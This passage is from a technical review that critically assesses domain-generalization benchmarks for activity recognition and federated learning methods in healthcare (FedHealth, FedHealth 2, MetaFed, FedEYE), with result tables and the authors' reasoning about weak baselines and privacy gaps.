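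| Method | Convolutional, source only | Convolutional, target labels | Transformer, source only | Transformer, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.8 | 70.9 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| ERM++ | 70.9 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Fishr | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| CORAL | 68.6 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 69.5 |
| Mixup | 66.9 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| LAG | 67.2 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| DDLearn | 59.1 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 60.0 |

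With source-only selection, ERM++ on the convolutional network was the only method to do significantly better than ERM across the 11 tasks ($p=0.042$). ERM++ is itself ordinary training with more careful use of data, starting weights and regularization. One success at this level among 15 comparisons could easily be luck. Nearly half of ERM++'s average lead came from a single task, the stress recordings divided by time, and on the transformer it did worse than ERM. But with only 11 tasks, the test could have missed a small but real advantage for some of the other methods.

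The results on the hardest tasks give Wang's earlier argument only partial support. On new body positions, none of the 15 alternatives beat ERM's 30.6% with the convolutional network, and CORAL scored only 18.7%. With the transformer, however, Mixup scored 46.4% on new positions, compared with 41.0% for ERM. On new datasets, none beat ERM with the transformer, but MMD alignment scored 39.8% with the convolutional network, compared with 35.1% for ERM. Specialised methods can therefore help on large shifts, but the gains depend on the network. Switching from the convolutional network to the transformer raised ERM's score on new positions by 10.4 points, more than any specialised method added on either network.

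Lu and colleagues suggest CORAL, Fish or Fishr to anyone unsure which method to use. Fish and Fishr both try to make the model change in similar ways during training, whichever source domain the data come from. This advice looks unsafe for a sensor that might move to another part of the body, because CORAL and Fish both scored about 12 points below ERM on the convolutional network when the sensor's position changed. In a separate test on new devices, all 16 methods scored between 5.8% and 8.0%, while guessing among 19 activities would give about 5%.

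The choice of settings could matter more than the choice of method. On new datasets with the convolutional network, choosing settings with target labels raised ERM from 35.1% to 45.1%. No specialised method came close when its settings were chosen from source data alone. Diversify's ten-point lead on new datasets is therefore weaker evidence for the method, since it may have involved such tuning. The benchmark can't test this because Diversify isn't among its 16 methods.

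The benchmark did include two of the group's other methods, LAG and DDLearn. LAG ranked 12th with the convolutional network and 3rd with the transformer, while DDLearn ranked 15th with both. Lu and colleagues say these results fall short of those in the original papers, and suggest that their changes to fit the methods into shared code may be partly responsible. Lu and Wang worked on both methods with Chen, so the benchmark isn't independent, but they had little reason to make their own methods look weak.

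### Independent tests and pretrained models

Napoli, Duarte and colleagues (2024) at the University of Campinas in Brazil tested the same question independently of Wang's group. *A benchmark for domain adaptation and generalization in smartphone-based human activity recognition* introduced DAGHAR, which puts six public smartphone datasets into a common format. Researchers can train a model on five of them and test it on the sixth as a new domain.

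Napoli and Borin (2025) used DAGHAR to test MixStyle, which blends the statistics of a network's internal features, and found that it significantly beat ERM. In *On the Components That Enable Robust Generalization in HAR Models*, Napoli and Borin (2026) found that MixStyle lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points on average. For this second study, they adopted DomainBed's procedures for training and model selection and tested four networks. Both studies used the same benchmark, so the change of procedure probably explains at least part of the reversal.

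Napoli and Borin's 2026 paper also tested DIFEX, a 2022 method by Lu, Wang, Chen and others. DIFEX trains half of the features to imitate a second network that receives only the phase of the signal's frequencies (their timing, without their strength). It aligns the other half across domains with CORAL. DIFEX was about 3.1 points less accurate than ERM, averaged over all the combinations they tried. Napoli and Borin used the developers' default weights for its three penalties, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

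Pretraining with a method called TF-C helped more. Before ordinary training, TF-C teaches each network to match a recording with its frequency spectrum, without using activity labels. This raised accuracy by about two points on average, but by only 1.1 points for plain ERM, from 65.7% to 66.8%. ERM improved on three of the four networks and lost 1.1 points on the other. They conclude that later studies should treat pretraining as part of the baseline, because a specialised method can look useful merely by making up for a poor starting point.

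Da Luz, Soto and colleagues (2026) examined pretraining on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Encoders and Self-Supervised Learning for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, training 11,232 models. They found that pretraining can outperform fully supervised training with fewer labelled examples. That would help with a patient whose movements are expensive to label, but an advantage with few labels doesn't by itself mean that a model will work well on a new dataset.

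These pretrained networks are small and learn only from sensor data. Lu and colleagues also tested a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. They used HARGPT, a method that puts raw sensor readings into a prompt and asks for the activity. The model scored about 5.5% on two groups of people, compared with 67.1% and 64.8% for small networks trained with ERM. Random guessing among the 12 activities would score about 8%. The language model had no training on the task, whereas the small networks had learned from other people in the same dataset. The result is evidence against using HARGPT with gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't show how well the much stronger language models available at the end of 2026 would do.

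Another approach is to train a language model to connect sensor signals with text. SensorLLM does this, and its developers reported strong results on new datasets. Lu and colleagues cite it but didn't include it in their comparison. A fair comparison would also have to check whether the language model's training data included the public recordings in these benchmarks, because if it did, the target would no longer be an unseen domain.

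## How does FedHealth train a shared model without pooling data, and does it work?

The group's adaptation methods assume that one computer can hold both the old data and the new, but health data often sit with companies and hospitals that can't share them. *FedHealth* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who uses wearables from two companies. Each company stores its records in its own cloud, and neither can train a model on the other's data. Even with enough data, one shared model would still fit many users poorly.

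FedHealth uses *federated learning* to train a model on separate datasets. Each data holder, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares the trained copy instead of the data. A client can be one person's phone or a whole hospital. FedHealth then uses transfer learning to personalize the shared model for each client.

### The training procedure

1. The server trains a neural network, the "cloud model", on public data.
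2. It sends this model to every client.
3. Each client trains the model further on its own labelled data.
4. The clients encrypt their parameters and upload them, and the server combines them into a new cloud model.
5. Each client downloads the new model and refits its upper layers to its own data.

The 2019 paper is vague about how the server combines the models. In the journal version of *FedHealth*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020) specify an average that gives every client equal weight.

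The encryption is *additively homomorphic*, which means that the server can add encrypted numbers without reading them. With $\langle a\rangle$ for the encrypted form of $a$,

$$\langle a\rangle+\langle b\rangle=\langle a+b\rangle$$

If two clients upload a parameter as $\langle 0.2\rangle$ and $\langle 0.4\rangle$, the server can add these to get $\langle 0.6\rangle$. Whoever holds the key can then decrypt the sum and halve it to get the average, 0.3.

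In the last step, the client freezes the convolutional layers, because the simple patterns they detect should be much the same for everyone. It retrains the upper layers, which are more specific to the task and the user, and adds a CORAL loss:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\left\|C_S-C_T\right\|_F^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the source and target covariance matrices, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, one with a variance of 1 in the source and 3 in the target, and the other with the same variance in both. The loss is then $2^2/16=0.25$. FedHealth multiplies this loss by 0.01 and adds it to the client's classification loss.

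The 2019 version of the FedHealth paper compares matrices that describe the networks' weights, because the client has no source data. The 2020 version compares matrices that describe features and uses the public data as the source, so each client needs access to that data as well as the cloud model.

### The smartphone test

Chen and colleagues tested FedHealth on a public dataset of 30 people who wore a phone at the waist during six activities, such as walking, climbing stairs and lying down. They trained the cloud model on data from 25 people and treated the other five as isolated users. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

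| Model | Mean | Range across the five users |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 87.2 | 83.1–92.2 |
| Random forest | 90.5 | 87.5–93.3 |
| Support vector machine | 94.1 | 81.9–98.6 |
| Cloud model, unadapted | 94.1 | 92.6–95.5 |
| FedHealth | 99.4 | 98.8–100.0 |

FedHealth made about a tenth as many errors as the unadapted cloud model. The paper breaks down errors by activity for only one user, for whom FedHealth recognized 88.9% of walking windows, up from 70.4%. Both figures are multiples of 1/27, so the test may have included as few as 27 walking windows, which would make the gain five windows.

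The comparison doesn't show that federation helped. The unadapted cloud model never saw the user's data, whereas FedHealth trained on labelled readings from that user. A phone that downloaded the cloud model, trained it on its owner's readings and never uploaded anything might have done just as well. Plain fine-tuning, which retrains the model without an alignment loss, also gave good results, as did replacing CORAL with MMD. So most of the gain probably came from the user's labelled data. Stratified transfer learning and MEDA don't need such labels, so the 99.4% isn't comparable with their scores.

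Chen and colleagues said they aimed to come very close to the performance of a model trained on everyone's pooled data, but their results table doesn't include such a model.

### The journal version and Parkinson's disease

In the journal version, Chen and colleagues describe a different alignment loss but report identical accuracies for the phone test, so it is unclear which loss produced them.

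The researchers also ran an experiment on Parkinson's disease. More than 130 patients at three hospitals did movement tests with a phone while a therapist rated their symptoms. The researchers used two of these tests and kept two severity levels for each. This time they included a model trained on pooled data as an upper bound. The table gives mean accuracy across the three hospitals, in per cent.

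| Test | Cloud model, unadapted | FedHealth | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm droop | 62.7 | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| Postural tremor | 55.6 | 74.9 | 83.1 |

FedHealth scored about eight points lower than pooled training on both tests, so it missed its target. The gap was larger than average at one hospital, where FedHealth scored 70.9% on tremor and the pooled model scored 87.3%.

The journal version also includes an experiment meant to separate the effect of federation from that of personalization. The averaged cloud model did better than the original cloud model even without personalization, and personalization improved it further. But the averaged model had learned from each hospital's own data as well as the other two hospitals' data, so the experiment can't show how much a hospital gains from its partners. The paper doesn't report the comparison needed to measure that gain, in which a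 hospital personalizes the original cloud model on its own.

The experiment also unrealistically treated 70% of each hospital's data as "public" and only the remaining 30% as private. The cloud model had therefore already trained on data from all three hospitals, yet on tremor it did little better than guessing between two equally common classes. Perhaps patients differ so much that FedHealth gained mainly from training on the same patients it was tested on. The paper doesn't specify whether the training and test sets contained different patients.

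### What the encryption protects

Neither version of FedHealth tests privacy by attacking the system. Both argue that nothing leaks because the clients encrypt what they share. Encryption protects the uploads, but every client also receives the finished model, which can retain traces of its training data. An attacker might be able to tell from the model's confidence whether a particular patient's readings were used in training. The papers also don't say who holds the decryption key. If the server has it, it could decrypt each client's upload separately.

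Other federated systems have this problem too. *Privacy-Preserving Technology Using Federated Learning and Blockchain in Protecting against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a study of retinal imaging, describes even state-of-the-art federated models as susceptible to privacy breaches. Since FedHealth, Chen's group has worked on stronger protection. dblp lists a 2023 paper on merging trained models with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single record.

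### FedHealth 2: giving similar clients more weight

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) say in *FedHealth 2* that the original method's need for large amounts of shared data is unrealistic in many situations. Their new method gives each client its own weighted average of all the clients' models, with more weight on those from similar clients.

To measure similarity, the method uses *batch normalization*, a common type of network layer that rescales signals using their mean and variance. Each client runs its data through the same pretrained network and uploads the means and variances at these layers. The server calculates a distance $d_{ij}$ between every two clients from these statistics, and sets the weight of client $j$'s model in client $i$'s average to

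$$w_{ij}=(1-\lambda)\frac{1/d_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}1/d_{ik}}\qquad(j\neq i)$$

The client's own model gets the weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, a hospital at distance 1 from a second hospital and distance 3 from a third would give its own model a weight of 0.5, the second hospital's 0.375 and the third's 0.125. Each client also keeps its own batch normalization layers instead of averaging them, an idea from the earlier method FedBN. These layers rescale signals to suit the client's own sensors or scanner.

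Chen and colleagues tested the method on the PAMAP2 activity recordings and a set of chest X-rays, splitting each among 20 artificial clients. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. FedAvg, the standard federated method, averages all the clients' models into one.

| Method | Activities | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 69.07 | 92.70 |
| FedAvg | 67.58 | 86.48 |
| FedBN | 67.56 | 82.26 |
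| FedHealth 2 | 81.14 | 94.82 |
| FedHealth 2, no pretrained network | 77.08 | 93.5 |

Standard federation did worse than training alone in both cases, so training alone is an important baseline. FedHealth 2 beat training alone on average, but 12 of the 20 activity clients scored higher alone. FedHealth 2 mainly helped clients that did very badly alone, some of which scored under 20%. No client scored below 69% with FedHealth 2.

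Even this comparison may be unreliable. The activity scores for clients training alone are fractions of about 182 windows, while the other methods' scores are fractions of about 442. The researchers seem to have tested the baseline on different, smaller sets, and they don't explain why.

The test also provides little evidence about how well the method works for new wearers, because Chen and colleagues divided the windows to give clients different mixes of activities rather than giving each client one person's recordings. Most of the improvement came from similarity weighting. Keeping normalization local helped only slightly, probably because it is meant for differences in the signals themselves.

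FedHealth 2 also relied on some shared data, because the researchers trained its starting network on a random 20% of the data. The version without this network scored four points lower on activities but still beat the other methods. The researchers didn't compare FedHealth 2 with the original FedHealth.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Adaptive Batchnorm for Healthcare*, present the same approach under the name FedAP, with identical activity results. They add three sets of abdominal CT images, again with artificial clients. On two of these sets, FedAP averaged 92.0% and 84.4%, compared with 88.2% and 80.4% for FedBN.

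Sharing normalization statistics raises a new privacy question. Lu and colleagues argue that it is safe because no existing work shows how to reconstruct a particular sample from the statistics. That is weak evidence, since researchers may not have tried very hard, and the statistics can reveal something about a hospital's patients even if no individual record can be reconstructed. Additive encryption can't hide the statistics from the server, because calculating the distances takes more than addition.

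### MetaFed: passing knowledge around a ring

FedHealth and FedAP need a central server that all participants trust. In *MetaFed*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) consider a group of hospitals and a group of companies serving people at home. Each group can run its own federation, but no organization oversees both.

MetaFed arranges the federations in a ring. Each one passes its model to the next, which uses it as a teacher. The receiving federation trains on its own data with the loss

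$$\ell=\ell_{\text{class}}+\lambda\left\|g_{\text{teacher}}(x)-g_{\text{student}}(x)\right\|^2$$

Here $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss, and $g(x)$ stands for the features that a network computes from an example $x$. The second term makes the student imitate the teacher's features, a technique called *knowledge distillation*. A federation that performs poorly first copies the teacher's model.

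After several rounds, the common model passes through the federations once more for personalization. Each federation compares it with its own model on validation data to set $\lambda$. If the common model does badly, $\lambda$ is 0 and the federation ignores that model. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is ten times as large when the common model leads by 20 points or more as when the two models tie.

To test how well MetaFed handles differences between people, Chen and colleagues divided PAMAP2's nine wearers into four groups. MetaFed averaged 86.1%, FedBN 85.0% and FedAvg 83.1%. MetaFed's lead over FedAvg was larger in the group where every method scored lowest, at 82.7% to 75.8%. The improvement of more than ten points reported in the abstract comes from another test, which used artificially uneven mixes of activities. All the groups contributed training data, so neither test measures performance on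 an unseen person.

The most realistic test used 11,616 phone recordings from 167 people at 16 hospitals, with each hospital as a federation. The task was to tell whether a person had Parkinson's disease.

| Method | Mean over hospitals | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 71.3 | 40.3 |
| FedBN | 80.9 | 58.7 |
| MetaFed | 87.4 | 66.2 |

This is the group's best evidence that personalization helps with real differences between hospitals. However, MetaFed scored only 66.2% at one hospital. It scored 100% at three others, but so did FedAvg, so their data may have been easy. The paper doesn't say whether recordings from one person could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, a model might learn to recognize people instead of the disease, since there are about 70 recordings per person.

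### FedEYE and larger models

*FedEYE* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that lets eye doctors set up federated training through a web page, with little programming. Chen's group built the platform with Aier Eye Hospital and installed it in five of the hospital's data centres. For the reported tests, they used FedAvg rather than one of the group's personalized methods.

On a public set of 712 eye images, four clients training alone scored between 72% and 76%, while the federated model scored 96%. On 83,484 retinal scans, federation raised the score only from roughly 96% to 99%. It seems to help most when each client has few images. But these clients were artificial, and Yan and colleagues list the data from Aier's own centres as evenly distributed, so the results don't show how well the platform performs when data differ between hospitals.

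Accuracy alone can mislead. When the small dataset was split unevenly, the ResNet network's accuracy stayed at about 90%, but its recall, the share of true cases it finds, fell from 88% to 63%, probably because it missed many cases of a less common condition. Another network's recall rose under the same split, so the effect depends on the network.

The review *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* calls FedEYE an important example but notes that clinical use also depends on factors such as quality control and validation at each site.

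Chen also co-wrote *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) with 32 others. It considers how to transfer knowledge between large general-purpose models and small local ones without sharing private data. The unsolved problems it lists include uneven data, the use of private data, and unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test whether larger models solve the problems that FedHealth left open.

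### The worst-served hospital

Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026), working independently of Chen's group, measured in *MedFL-Stress* how much federated training hurts performance at the worst-served hospital. They divided brain scans among four simulated hospitals, left one hospital's scans unchanged, and altered the others' contrast, brightness or sharpness to imitate different scanners. The models' task was to outline tumours. The table gives Dice scores, which measure overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1.

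| Training | Mean | Worst hospital | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.659 | 0.622 | 0.055 |
| FedAvg | 0.640 | 0.592 | 0.085 |
| FedBN | 0.634 | 0.584 | 0.081 |

Compared with pooling the data, federation lowered the mean score by only 0.019, but it lowered the worst-served hospital's score by 0.030. Most of the gap between hospitals was also present with pooled data, so sharing everything wouldn't have removed it.

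Local normalization, which FedHealth 2 and FedAP also use, didn't help the worst-scoring hospital here. In a smaller experiment repeated with five random starting points, FedBN's worst-hospital score was about the same as FedAvg's but varied nearly twice as much. Naseer and colleagues suggest that each hospital had too few images per round to estimate its normalization statistics well. They didn't test similarity weighting or MetaFed, either of which might do better.

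The figures in the table come from one run per method, so the extra loss from federation is uncertain. Naseer and colleagues didn't train a model on each hospital's data alone, and neither did Chen and colleagues in the MetaFed tests. Without that baseline, the worst-served hospital can't tell whether it would do better by joining the federation or by training its own model.
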